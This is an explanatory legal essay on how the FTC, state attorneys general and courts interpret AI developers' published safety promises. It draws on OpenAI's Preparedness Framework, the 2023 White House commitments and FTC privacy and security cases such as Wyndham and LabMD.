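# How Courts and Consumer-Protection Enforcers Interpret AI Safety Promises After a Dispute Arises

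## How a published safety promise becomes a legal question

AI companies publicly state what they do, or will do, to keep their systems safe. Any such statement is a safety promise, whether it appears in a formal policy, a pledge to a government or an advertisement. In the United States, no court or agency decides what these promises mean when a company publishes them. A judge or consumer-protection enforcer interprets a promise later, if at all, usually because something has gone wrong and someone argues that the company broke it.

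On the first page of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, OpenAI promises not to deploy models that cross certain capability thresholds until it has built safeguards that "sufficiently minimize the associated risks of severe harm". The framework is OpenAI's policy on the most dangerous abilities a model might acquire. According to a footnote, harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars, but no footnote defines "sufficiently". OpenAI assigns that judgment to its Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of its own leaders, and leaves the final decision to top management.

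On September 1, 2026, OpenAI applied the sentence to Astra, the first model it had placed at its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concludes, "we believe Astra's safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". If OpenAI promised only to follow a procedure, it probably kept the promise, provided the right people looked at the evidence and honestly reached that view. But if it promised that the risk would actually be low enough, it could follow every step and still break the promise because the remaining risk was too high. OpenAI's evidence included a test of jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions. Astra refused 91.5% of the harmful cyber requests, compared with 59% for an earlier model, and there were further safeguards behind the refusals. An outsider cannot look up whether 91.5% is sufficient. OpenAI undertakes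 to choose an efficacy threshold for each safeguard, but it describes its published examples as illustrative and warns against treating them as a definitive checklist.

OpenAI and its critics already disagree about how much the phrase "sufficiently minimize" commits the company to do, and neither has the authority to settle the question. OpenAI's announcement of the framework, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), advertised stronger requirements for what the phrase means in practice. AI Lab Watch's critical review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, found nothing in the safeguards sections about the level of assurance and concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

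### The kinds of promise, and why their words are open

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is a safety framework, a published document in which a developer states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and which safeguards it applies when it finds them. Google DeepMind (2025) also has one and added a new tier of capability levels to it in April 2026. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices correspond to new legal duties, including those in California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it.

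In July 2023 seven AI companies agreed to eight voluntary commitments at the White House, and nine more signed later. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that the text contained no criteria for deciding whether the signatories had kept them, so it broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. Some of these are still vague. One is whether a company "empowers" its trust and safety teams, and it is hard to say what would count as failing to do so. The average score was 53%, but a zero can mean either that a company did nothing or that it published nothing about what it did. A court could order the company to hand over the missing documents, which the researchers could not do.

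A system card, the report on tests, risks and safeguards that a developer publishes with a model, tends to be more concrete. It mostly describes past tests, so a statement in it can be false when published, whereas a promise about future conduct is usually broken only by a later event. But system cards also change. OpenAI (2026) added a note to the GPT-6 Astra card on September 22, 2026, because it had updated some of the alignment evaluations and had results for the new versions. OpenAI's published summary of results for the same model also mixes measurements with broader assurances, such as that Astra is "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios".

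Safety promises also appear in marketing, which reaches far more people than any framework does. The Arizona Attorney General's *Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI for Deceiving Arizonans* (October 2026) concerns marketing claims about the safety of ChatGPT.

Across all four kinds, the decisive words are often adjectives and adverbs, such as "adequate", "sufficient" and "robust". Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the median score was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many thresholds depended on terms such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition attached. For big decisions such as pausing development, most companies used phrases like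 "may consider" or "as appropriate". Stelling and colleagues concede that the benchmark is demanding for a young field, and they scored whether a commitment was present on paper, not whether the company honored it. They also allow that the discretion may be pragmatic. A developer cannot easily specify safeguards for a model that does not exist yet. That is a fair defense of vague drafting, but it doesn't help anyone who later has to decide whether the company complied.

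In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) sort the framework's provisions by force, as things it allows, encourages, requests or demands, and classify none of its safety measures as demands. Their best evidence is the clause that lets OpenAI's chief executive, or a designee, approve or reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations. Their remark that the framework is materially just a PDF file is weaker, because a signed contract can be a PDF file too, and a court would still have to decide whether the framework binds anybody.

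Even blunt wording can be open to dispute. For a model at the Critical level, OpenAI wrote that it would "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and controls that met a Critical standard. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level, and that it was pausing internal activities with the model that did not yet meet its strengthened security controls. A competent lawyer could credibly argue either side of whether a model is Critical when the company "cannot rule out" that it is, whether pausing some activities is a halt, and whether the clause still required a halt if the strengthened controls were themselves the Critical standard.

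A company can also rewrite its safety promises. OpenAI once promised not to release models above "medium" risk, but it replaced that promise in April 2025 (Fortune, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, 2025). By August 2026 it was rewriting the framework again (Constantin, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026). Anyone disputing what a promise meant must therefore first establish which version was public on the relevant date.

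### Four routes into court

No general law governs safety promises, so a person or office that wants to hold a company to its words has to use a law made for something else, usually one of four. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deception under the federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. A state attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, can do the same under that state's consumer-protection law. Someone who made an agreement with the company can sue for breach of contract, and a related set of claims protects the purposes of charities, which matters because some AI developers began as nonprofits. Investors can sue over statements that misled them.

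Three of the four depend on materiality, meaning whether a statement would matter to the decision of the consumer or investor it reached. *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (2024) describes a mortgage company that advertised that it encrypted data but did so only in transit. A borrower deciding whether to send in financial records would care about that, but not about a misstatement of the year the company opened its office.

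| Route | Who may sue | Whose understanding counts | What the claimant must prove | What the claimant can win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTC | The Commission alone | A reasonable consumer | A material statement, omission or practice likely to mislead | An order to stop; in some cases redress for consumers; civil penalties, mainly for breaking an earlier order or a rule |
| State attorney general | The attorney general; many states also let consumers sue | Usually a reasonable consumer | Much the same as for the FTC, with variations by state | An injunction, restitution and civil penalties, often for a first violation |
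| Contract or charity claim | A party to the agreement; for a charity, chiefly the state attorney general | The parties, judged by their words and dealings; for a charity, the purpose in its founding documents | A binding agreement or charitable duty, and a breach of it | Damages or an order to perform; for a charity, orders that protect its assets |
| Investor suit | People who bought or sold the company's securities | A reasonable investor | Under the main federal fraud rule, a material misstatement, made knowingly or recklessly, that caused a loss | Damages |

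The answer can depend on whose understanding counts. *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't "Just Voluntary"* (2023), a legal commentary on the White House pledges, argues that wiggle room in the wording protects a company less than one might think, because the FTC looks at the overall message to an ordinary consumer, "not to a contracts lawyer". Under that approach, the plain sentence on the first page of OpenAI's framework may count for more than the procedure ten pages later. A business partner who had negotiated over the same text with lawyers would find it harder to ignore the procedure.

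Materiality is harder to prove, at least for frameworks. Few ChatGPT subscribers are likely to have read the *Preparedness Framework* before paying, and a company could argue that the framework's wording affected no consumer's decision. An enforcer would respond by citing places where the company repeated the assurance to a wider public. *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't "Just Voluntary"* makes this point about the 2023 pledges, which several companies also announced and explained on their own websites.

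### The stages of a case

A government case usually begins out of public view. *FTC Consumer Protection Investigations and Enforcement* explains that the FTC may open with an informal access letter or a formal demand, and that most such requests stay confidential. In consumer-protection matters, the formal demand is a civil investigative demand, which can compel documents, testimony and written answers to questions (FTC, 2025). A company can petition the Commission to narrow or cancel the demand. If the company refuses to comply, the Commission has to ask a federal court to enforce the demand. State attorneys general can also issue subpoenas, and California's served several on OpenAI before suing it in November 2026. Private claimants generally have no comparable power at this stage. They must draft their case from public documents and leaks, even though the company holds most of the facts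 about its safeguards.

The complaint that starts the lawsuit contains the first formal interpretation of the promise, but it presents only one side's view. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI's assurances of "robust monitoring" are misleading, and the company has yet to answer that allegation in court. The FTC's threshold for issuing a complaint is low, since the Commission needs only "reason to believe" that someone is breaking the law.

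Next, the company will often file a motion to dismiss, an early request to end the case because the complaint describes no legal wrong even if every fact in it is true. In federal court, the judge decides whether the claim is plausible; California's state courts have a similar procedure called a demurrer. A judge who denies the motion has decided only that the claimant's reading of the promise is possible, so it is easy to read too much into headlines about a court "siding with" a plaintiff at this stage.

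At this stage, companies also argue that their promises are puffery, meaning praise or aspiration too vague for a reasonable person to rely on, and so no basis for a suit. "The safest assistant in the world" would probably qualify, but "refused 91.5% of requests" in a named test would not, because it is either true or false. Many real sentences fall between the two. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* calls Astra "our most aligned model to date", which sounds like praise, but bases the phrase on evaluations in which Astra respected explicit restrictions more often than its predecessor. A claimant would argue that this comparison gives the phrase a factual meaning. A judge who dismisses a claim because the words are puffery does interpret the promise, but only by ruling out any meaning that a reasonable person could rely on.

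If a claim survives a motion to dismiss, it moves to discovery, where each side must hand over documents and answer questions under oath. This may be the first time anyone outside the company sees what its staff thought a word like "sufficient" required. How much that evidence matters depends on the type of claim. In a contract case, drafts and negotiations can help a court choose between two meanings of an ambiguous term. In a deception case under the FTC Act, the company's private understanding matters less than how consumers understood the words, because the claimant need not show intent. Investors suing for fraud usually rely heavily on internal messages, because they must show that someone knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true.

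After discovery, either side can ask for summary judgment, a ruling without trial on the ground that no important fact is in dispute. Otherwise the case goes to trial. If a promise ever gets an authoritative interpretation, it happens at one of these two stages. A judge who decides the case will normally explain what the words meant, but a jury may settle the dispute with only a yes or no, so other companies have to guess at its reasoning.

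Most disputes never reach a court ruling on what the promise meant. FTC cases usually end in a consent order, a settlement that binds the company for years. According to the FTC overview, the company can sign without admitting liability, but it gives up its right to have a court review the order. The Commission then takes public comments, normally for thirty days, before deciding whether to make the order final. If the company later violates the order, it can face a civil penalty for each violation. The order's terms are negotiated, so they reflect what the agency would accept and the company would sign. No judge has decided whether the agency read the original promise correctly.

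The loser at trial can appeal. If the FTC brought the case before its own administrative law judge, the appeal goes first to the full Commission, the same body that issued the complaint, then to a federal court of appeals and perhaps the Supreme Court. Appeals produce precedent, meaning decisions that other courts must follow in later cases. Suppose the federal appeals court for the western states held that a bare promise of "robust monitoring" is puffery. Federal trial judges in California would have to apply that holding in similar cases, while a federal judge in New York could disagree. A trial judge's reading binds the parties but not other judges.

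Once the FTC has found a practice deceptive in a litigated administrative case and issued a final order, it can also seek civil penalties from other companies that knowingly do the same thing. It typically sends them a copy or synopsis of the decision first. A consent order is not enough, because the FTC has not litigated the question.

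## The FTC's cases over privacy and security promises

The FTC has been interpreting voluntary corporate promises since the late 1990s, when websites began posting privacy policies. No general federal law required most companies to have a privacy policy or specified what it had to contain. But if a company published a policy and broke it, the FTC could charge the company with deception. Contract law might have served the same purpose, but Solove and Hartzog (2014), in *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy*, found barely a handful of attempts to enforce privacy policies as contracts. In 2004, federal judges in Minnesota and North Dakota rejected such claims against Northwest Airlines. The North Dakota judge reasoned that broad statements of company policy do not generally create contractual duties.

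AI safety frameworks resemble early privacy policies, and the privacy cases are the fullest record of how an enforcer interprets words like "reasonable" and "appropriate".

### The test for deception

Under the FTC's (1983) *Policy Statement on Deception*, a statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material to that consumer's decision. Two commissioners dissented from the policy statement, but the FTC (2016) described the test in the same terms three decades later and has since applied it to AI companies.

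The FTC interprets a statement by the net impression it leaves, looking at "the entire mosaic, rather than each tile separately", a phrase it took from an earlier case. Fine print therefore gives a company limited protection. Accurate text may not correct a false headline, because a reasonable person may read only the headline, and a routine disclaimer may not correct a misleading message.

Under the FTC's rule for ambiguous claims, a seller is liable if reasonable consumers could take a claim in two ways and one of them is false. A court interpreting a contract, by contrast, would normally try to settle on a single meaning. Under the FTC's rule, OpenAI could not defend its promise to "sufficiently minimize" severe harm just by showing that the words can reasonably describe a procedure. It would have to show that no reasonable consumer would take them as a promise about the actual level of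 risk.

The FTC does not hold a company responsible for every misunderstanding. Its example is a person who believes that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. The FTC also judges an advertisement aimed at doctors by what doctors know, so it might read a system card written for security engineers differently from a ChatGPT advertisement.

The FTC generally leaves puffery alone, but it decides for itself what counts as puffery. It once rejected the argument that calling a television antenna an "electronic miracle" was puffery, because the phrase added weight to the seller's other exaggerated claims. The FTC can also act on an opinion if the speaker does not honestly hold it, misrepresents the basis for it, or phrases it so that a reasonable person would take it as a statement of fact. OpenAI therefore gained only partial protection by writing "we believe" before its conclusion about Astra's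 safeguards.

The FTC presumes that a claim is material if it is express or significantly involves health or safety. This makes it less of a problem for the FTC that few ChatGPT subscribers have read the *Preparedness Framework*, but doesn't eliminate the problem. The presumption about express claims rests on the idea that a business wouldn't pay to advertise something its customers didn't care about, and a technical policy on a company's website is not obviously an advertisement.

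### Four promises and the FTC's readings of them

Eli Lilly, the maker of the antidepressant Prozac, ran an email service that reminded people to take their medication. The company told them in its privacy policy that its websites had "security measures in place", including industry-standard encryption, to protect the confidentiality of what they submitted. On June 27, 2001, an employee used a new program to email subscribers that the service was ending. The message listed all 669 subscribers in the "To:" line, so each could see the others' addresses.

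In its complaint in *In the Matter of Eli Lilly and Company* (2002), the FTC read the policy as an implied claim that Lilly took steps "appropriate under the circumstances" to protect personal information. The word "appropriate" was the FTC's own. Lilly had mostly described a technical feature of its websites, but the FTC treated that description as a promise about how the company managed its employees. It called the claim false because Lilly had not properly trained its staff, had not supervised an employee who had no experience with such a program, and had not tested the program first. The FTC did not allege that the encryption was missing, and it considered the claim false even though it accepted that the disclosure was unintentional.

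Lilly settled without admitting a violation. The FTC's order barred the company from misrepresenting how well it protected personal information and required a security program with an annual written review. The order ran for twenty years, until May 2022. Lilly paid nothing, and the ACLU, a civil liberties group, said it would ask the FTC to add a fine and damages for the subscribers.

In August 2002 the FTC announced a settlement with Microsoft over Passport, which let people sign in to many websites with one password. Microsoft had told users that Passport "achieves a high level of Web Security". In *In the Matter of Microsoft Corporation* (2002), the FTC read this as a claim that Microsoft used measures "reasonable and appropriate under the circumstances", though the phrase sounds like puffery. The FTC had used almost the same formula for Lilly. It alleged that Microsoft lacked reasonable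 procedures to prevent unauthorized access, detect it, monitor the system for weaknesses, and keep the records needed for a security audit. It alleged that these failings "taken together" made the claim false, but did not specify which would have been enough alone. The phrase "taken together" later caused the agency trouble in court.

The FTC brought its Passport case against Microsoft without alleging that anyone had broken into the service. "Even absent known security breaches, we will not wait to act," its chairman, Timothy Muris, said in the FTC's announcement (2002). EPIC, a privacy group that had filed a complaint about Microsoft in July 2001, pointed to a series of breaches since then, some involving Passport, but the FTC's case did not depend on them. An enforcer could use the same theory against an AI company that overstated its safeguards, without waiting for a disaster.

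Microsoft had also promised "faster safer online purchases" to people who stored their card details in Passport Wallet. The FTC read this as a comparison with purchases from the same site without the wallet, and alleged that for most buyers the security was identical. OpenAI's description of Astra as "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios" also raises the question of what it is being compared with.

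Microsoft executive Brad Smith replied that the company had always considered its measures reasonable by industry standards, but that security needs had evolved. Microsoft agreed to run a security program and have an outside party review it, again for twenty years. Next TV's *Microsoft settles with FTC* reported that fines of $11,000 per violation per day would apply only to future misrepresentations.

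Snapchat's main promise left little to interpret. The messaging app told users that photos and videos would disappear forever once the sender's timer ran out. In 2014 the FTC alleged that recipients could easily keep them, for instance by using other apps that connected to Snapchat's service and ignored the timer. In the same complaint, the FTC challenged a vaguer promise, that Snapchat took reasonable steps to protect personal information. It alleged that Snapchat had not checked whether people registering a phone number had that phone, and had not limited how many numbers one account could look up. Attackers exploited the lookup feature to match 4.6 million usernames with phone numbers. Snapchat paid no fine but accepted a twenty-year order that required a privacy program and outside assessments.

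Zoom advertised its videoconferences as end-to-end encrypted, which security specialists understand to mean that only the people in a conversation hold the keys to it. But Zoom kept keys that could have given it access to its customers' meetings. In April 2020 the company wrote that it had never intended to deceive anyone, but conceded that its use of the term differed from the commonly accepted definition. The FTC's complaint that November adopted the accepted definition, even though most people on a Zoom call could not have defined the term. Relying on specialists' definitions works well when specialists agree, but it would work less well for "aligned" or "robust monitoring", which AI researchers use loosely.

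The order against Zoom, which became final in February 2021, was more detailed than the earlier ones. Zoom had to check software updates for security flaws, run a program to find and fix vulnerabilities, and deploy specific protections such as multi-factor authentication. Two of the five commissioners dissented. One, Rohit Chopra, objected that the settlement did nothing for affected users and cost Zoom no money.

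### How "reasonable security" gained content

A company that read only the Microsoft complaint would have learned little about what "reasonable" security required. Solove and Hartzog compared more than a decade of complaints and compiled a list of over a dozen practices that the FTC had treated as inadequate. The table gives a few of the cases behind the list.

| Complaint | Some of the failings the FTC alleged |
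|---|---|
| Eli Lilly (2002) | Too little staff training; no test of a program before using it on customers' data |
| Guess? (2003) | Exposure to common, well-known attacks on websites; sensitive data in plain text |
| BJ's Wholesale Club (2005) | Keeping data with no continuing need for it; inadequate measures to detect intruders |
| CardSystems (2006) | Weak passwords; no readily available barriers between its computers and the internet |
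| HTC (2013) | No adequate process for testing the security of its phone software |

Each complaint applied the general standard to particular facts, which other companies' lawyers could then treat as examples of what to avoid. Solove and Hartzog compare this to the law of negligence, in which judges began with a broad duty of care and gradually added more definite rules. They write that companies' promises, if anything, became vaguer over time, as lawyers tried to avoid specific commitments. This gave companies little protection, because the FTC kept finding specific failings behind general promises.

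AI companies should probably not count on vague wording to protect them either. But the FTC drew its list from security measures that were already ordinary practice and often cheap, such as encryption, firewalls and software updates, and it could point to a company that had skipped them. It would have fewer settled practices to draw on if it had to decide whether an AI developer's defenses against jailbreaks were "robust".

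From 2005 the FTC also brought data-security cases that did not depend on a promise, relying instead on its separate power over unfair practices. A practice is unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The agency alleged much the same security failings in both kinds of case. But the two main appeals court decisions on the FTC's security cases concern unfairness, and neither court ruled on what a security promise meant.

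### Whether the settlements amount to law

Nearly all of these cases ended in settlements. Solove and Hartzog argue that the settlements nonetheless work like common law, the rules judges build up case by case. The FTC publishes each complaint and order and rarely departs from earlier ones, and its staff cited them in internal memos when proposing new cases. Lawyers study them closely and advise clients accordingly. Many state consumer-protection laws also direct courts to look to the FTC's interpretations, so the agency's reading of a promise can carry over into state cases.

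The FTC had a practical reason to work through individual cases. It can write general rules on deceptive practices, but only through a procedure so burdensome that, by 2010, the agency had not used it for a new rule in 32 years. Szoka (2014) traces the agency's retreat to 1980, when Congress added procedural requirements after a confrontation over the FTC's ambitions. With limited staff and no workable way to write rules, the FTC chose cases that would send a message to an industry. Toby Levin, a former FTC attorney, told Solove and Hartzog that the audience for a consent order was "every similarly situated company".

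Solove and Hartzog admit that the comparison has limits. A settlement does not formally bind any other company, and the FTC has no strict duty to be consistent. A company may settle to avoid publicity even if it could have won. Terms that suit one company may be unworkable for a smaller one.

Critics see these limits as reasons to reject the comparison. Gerard Stegmaier and Wendell Bartnick, two lawyers whom Solove and Hartzog cite, described the FTC's data-security requirements as "hidden" and criticized the agency for not using its rulemaking power to clarify them. Jan Rybnicek and Joshua Wright, who was then an FTC commissioner, called the common-law method a failure and asked for formal guidelines. Their article, which PogoWasRight introduces in *Defining Section 5 of the FTC Act*, was mainly about unfair competition rather than privacy, but they also responded to Solove and Hartzog.

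Solove and Hartzog make a good case that a careful lawyer could predict the FTC's next move from its past settlements, though some of their evidence comes from former FTC officials and from lawyers who advise companies on what the FTC will do. It is much harder to infer that the FTC's readings were correct. An agency can be consistent and still be wrong, and almost no company besides Wyndham and LabMD has made the FTC defend its position before a judge.

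### Wyndham and fair notice

Hackers broke into the hotel group Wyndham's computer systems three times in 2008 and 2009. According to the FTC, they obtained payment-card details from more than 619,000 consumers, which led to at least $10.6 million in fraud losses. Wyndham's privacy policy had promised "industry standard practices" and "commercially reasonable efforts", including firewalls. The FTC sued in 2012, alleging that the policy was deceptive and that the security was unfair. The trial judge declined to dismiss either claim, but Wyndham's appeal covered only unfairness.

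Wyndham argued that it had been denied due process because it never had fair notice of the security standards it was supposed to meet. It wanted the court to ask whether it could have known the FTC's interpretation of the statute with "ascertainable certainty". The Third Circuit rejected that standard in *Federal Trade Commission v. Wyndham Worldwide Corporation* (2015), partly because of Wyndham's own arguments. Courts apply the strict standard when they defer to an agency's interpretation, but Wyndham had insisted, seven times by the judges' count, that the FTC had produced no interpretation that deserved deference. The judges said they would therefore interpret the statute themselves, and that fair notice required only that Wyndham could foresee that a court could find its conduct unlawful.

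The FTC alleged that Wyndham had no firewall at critical points in its network, and that at one hotel the username and password for remote access were both "micros", the name of the software's developer. The judges thought the possibility of liability should have been "painfully clear" to Wyndham after the second break-in. They acknowledged that there would be closer cases, but held that companies have no right to a standard precise enough to eliminate them.

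The Third Circuit said the FTC's earlier complaints gave companies useful notice of which practices the commissioners considered unlawful. The judges matched all the allegations in the 2006 CardSystems complaint with similar ones against Wyndham. But in a footnote they agreed with Wyndham that the FTC's consent orders were "of little use" as notice, because the orders admitted no liability and mainly told the defendant what to do in future. In another footnote they wondered whether it was fair to expect a company in 2008 to have read any of these complaints or orders. The FTC's lawyer said a careful general counsel would have, but could not give an example of the agency telling the public to consult them.

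The decision therefore supports only part of Solove and Hartzog's thesis. A complaint against one AI company could help warn its competitors, but the terms of a later settlement would do much less. A commentary on JD Supra adds that the FTC cannot prove a company acted unfairly just by showing that it fell short of what other companies had agreed to in settlements. Wyndham settled in December 2015, so no trial court decided what it had promised by writing "commercially reasonable".

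### AMG Capital and money

In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court ended the FTC's use of the legal provision it had most often relied on to recover money for consumers. The agency had won about $1.27 billion from a payday-lending business. The justices held unanimously that the provision it had sued under allows injunctions but not restitution or the surrender of profits. The FTC can still seek redress for deception through a slower process, in which it must first obtain a final administrative order and then persuade a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. The FTC would probably not meet that standard if a company's safety promise was honest but overconfident.

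This mattered less for privacy promises than for ordinary fraud, since Lilly, Microsoft and Snapchat had paid nothing for their first violations. The large sums come later, when a company breaks an order. In 2019, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated its 2012 privacy order. Much of the FTC's power over a promise therefore depends on whether it can write an order that a court will enforce.

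### LabMD and orders to be "reasonable"

LabMD was a small cancer-testing laboratory. LimeWire, a file-sharing program installed on its billing manager's computer against company policy, exposed a file with the personal details of 9,300 people. In 2008 a security firm called Tiversa downloaded the file and offered to sell LabMD its services. LabMD refused, and Tiversa later arranged for the FTC to receive the file.

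The FTC charged LabMD with unfairness in 2013. An administrative law judge dismissed the case because the agency had not proved that anyone had suffered, or was likely to suffer, substantial injury. In 2016 the commissioners overruled the judge and ordered LabMD, which by then had stopped operating, to maintain a "reasonably designed" security program for twenty years.

In *LabMD, Inc. versus Federal Trade Commission*, Tjoflat (2018) wrote for a three-judge panel of the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia. The panel assumed for the sake of argument that LabMD's conduct had been unfair, but threw out the FTC's order because the order required LabMD to overhaul its entire security program without prohibiting any particular conduct. The court wrote that the order held LabMD to "an indeterminable standard of reasonableness" (quoted in Washington Legal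 Foundation, 2018).

The judges worried about how the FTC would enforce such an order. To have a company held in contempt, the agency would need clear and convincing evidence of a violation. If the order required only "reasonable" security, a judge would have no fixed standard for measuring the company's program, and the FTC could not prove its case. The agency would have to ask for a more specific order. Crowell & Moring's *Eleventh Circuit Reins in the Federal Trade Commission* explains that the trial judge would then end up micromanaging compliance. Punishing a company under such a vague order would also deny it due process.

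In the same opinion, Tjoflat wrote that if the FTC had complained only about LimeWire, it could have ordered LabMD to eliminate the possibility of employees installing unauthorized programs. Instead, the FTC alleged that several practices were inadequate "taken together", the phrase it had used in the Microsoft complaint. The law firm commentary *FTC Rebuked in LabMD Case* described the decision as a rebuke to an agency that relied on consent decrees to get what it could not otherwise require. The FTC responded by writing more specific orders, including the Zoom order.

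If the FTC proved that an AI company had overstated its safeguards and ordered it to keep "adequate" ones, that order would very likely fail in the Eleventh Circuit. If the company's expert testified that refusing 91.5% of harmful requests was adequate and the FTC's expert disagreed, the judge would have no more basis for choosing between them than in LabMD's case. Courts elsewhere could disagree, but a company can challenge an FTC order in any circuit where it does business, so a national AI developer could choose the Eleventh. A company that settled would give up that challenge, but it could probably still argue, if the FTC later sought penalties, that "adequate" was too vague for anyone to prove a violation.

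A ban on misrepresentation, like the first part of the Lilly order, is easier to defend in court because it forbids an identifiable act. However, a company could comply by promising less, without making its models safer. The FTC could also order specific steps, such as running a named set of jailbreak tests before every release, giving an outside assessor the results, and withholding a model while a known way around its safeguards still works. A judge could tell whether the company had taken these steps, but they might become outdated before the order expired. FTC orders often last twenty years, and OpenAI was rewriting its framework sixteen months after the previous version.

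The FTC might make an order specific enough to enforce by having the company set its own thresholds. For example, an order could require OpenAI to record its efficacy threshold for each safeguard before testing, and forbid release if the safeguard fell short. OpenAI could update the thresholds as the technology changed, but it would also decide how high to set them.

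## The FTC and AI companies' promises since 2023

Senior officials of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Inflection announced the eight White House commitments at a public ceremony on July 21, 2023. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models for a list of dangers, protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), report publicly on what their systems can and cannot do, and prioritize research on risks to society. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The White House called the commitments voluntary, and advocacy groups and some members of Congress responded that the country still needed enforceable rules.

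Four days after the ceremony, the law firm Kelley Drye argued in *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't "Just Voluntary"* that the FTC could enforce the commitments in the same way as privacy policies. One precedent it cited was the US-EU Safe Harbor, a program in which American companies promised to follow certain privacy principles when handling Europeans' data. Joining was voluntary, but the FTC brought numerous cases against companies that falsely claimed to comply.

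Those cases were easier than a case about AI testing would be. Companies had to renew their Safe Harbor certification every year, and many of the FTC's targets had let it lapse while their websites still advertised it. The FTC could check whether a certification was current against a government list, but no government keeps a list of companies that have tested their AI models properly.

### Applying the deception test to the commitments

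The Kelley Drye commentary concedes that many of the commitments are vague or concern future actions. It considers at least two enforceable from the start: testing models internally and externally for the listed risks, and reporting capabilities and limitations to users. These are probably the best candidates for enforcement. The listed risks include biological and nuclear threats and cyber capabilities. If a company had done no external testing for any of these risks, the FTC would not have to decide how much testing was enough. Proving that a company had failed to "prioritize" research would be much harder.

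A company could still dispute which models it had promised to test. Wang and colleagues point out that the July 2023 commitments covered only models more powerful overall than "the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples. If "current" means July 2023, the promise covers every leading model released since, but if it means the time of each release, a company that stays slightly behind its rivals never has to test a model under the commitment. In September 2023 the White House changed the benchmark to each company's own most advanced model. The companies also said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, so a company could argue that some of its commitments ended then.

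The FTC would probably give these qualifications little weight, because it looks at the net impression on an ordinary consumer. Someone who saw the ceremony on the news would have heard that the companies had agreed to test their models for danger, but nothing about the definition of the frontier.

The FTC would also have to show that the companies were addressing consumers. Several companies repeated the commitments on their own websites. Microsoft's version covered testing, cybersecurity and compliance with a federal risk-management framework, and OpenAI posted the commitments with an explanation of why they mattered. These posts would make better evidence than the White House document, because each company chose the words and published them under its own name. OpenAI could reply that its post, titled "Moving AI governance forward", was meant for governments and not to sell subscriptions.

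Materiality is the hardest element of a deception case for the FTC to prove here. The FTC presumes that safety claims are material, but it developed that presumption for products that might hurt the buyer. Testing whether a model can help someone make biological weapons mostly protects people other than the buyer. A person choosing between two chatbots might still care about that testing, and the FTC could commission a survey to find out, but assuming so would be risky. A business customer would have a more obvious reason to care about the cybersecurity commitments.

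### How much interpretation the scoring needed

The study by Wang and colleagues gives some idea of what proving a breach would involve. They scored 16 companies one or zero on each of their 30 indicators. They took the wording of the indicators directly from the commitments. They used only what the companies had published by the end of 2024, and excluded leaks and press reports.

Two of the researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 363 of the 480, or 75.6%. They call this substantial agreement, but two people guessing at random would have agreed about half the time if they gave ones as often as the final scores did, which was just over half the time. All four researchers then discussed the other 117 items until they agreed on a score for each. They say ambiguous wording was a core source of the disagreement, and they developed more specific criteria as they went.

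OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple came last with 13.3%. Some of the results depend heavily on choices that another reader could have made differently:

- Companies scored best on watermarking audio and images, with an average of 92.2%, partly because companies that made no audio or image models received full marks. Among the eight that did make them, the average was 83.9%.
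- To get the point for "empowering" its trust and safety team, a company had to identify the team and document that it had adequate resources or authority. Only Google and Inflection passed.
- Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organizations, even though end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers gave credit for constructive steps even if a company's other conduct contradicted them.

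The FTC would be unlikely to give credit on that basis, since one good partnership would not correct a misleading overall impression.

The results were also unclear for the two commitments that Kelley Drye considered enforceable. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had documented testing for all the listed risks. OpenAI, the top scorer, got a zero for reporting its systems' limitations, though a more lenient reader might well have given it the point for its published system cards. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on protecting model weights, but companies have good security reasons not to publish details of that protection. Even if the FTC obtained those details, it would have to decide what protection was adequate.

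### What the FTC has said and done

Kelley Drye predicted that the FTC "probably will" enforce the commitments, and the agency's public statements over the next year and a half gave that view some support. MediaPost's *FTC Warns AI Companies To Keep Privacy Promises* quotes the agency's 2024 warning that companies selling access to AI models must keep their commitments to customers "regardless of how or where the commitment was made". That principle is broad enough to cover a safety framework, but the FTC's examples concerned privacy, such as a promise not to train models on customers' data.

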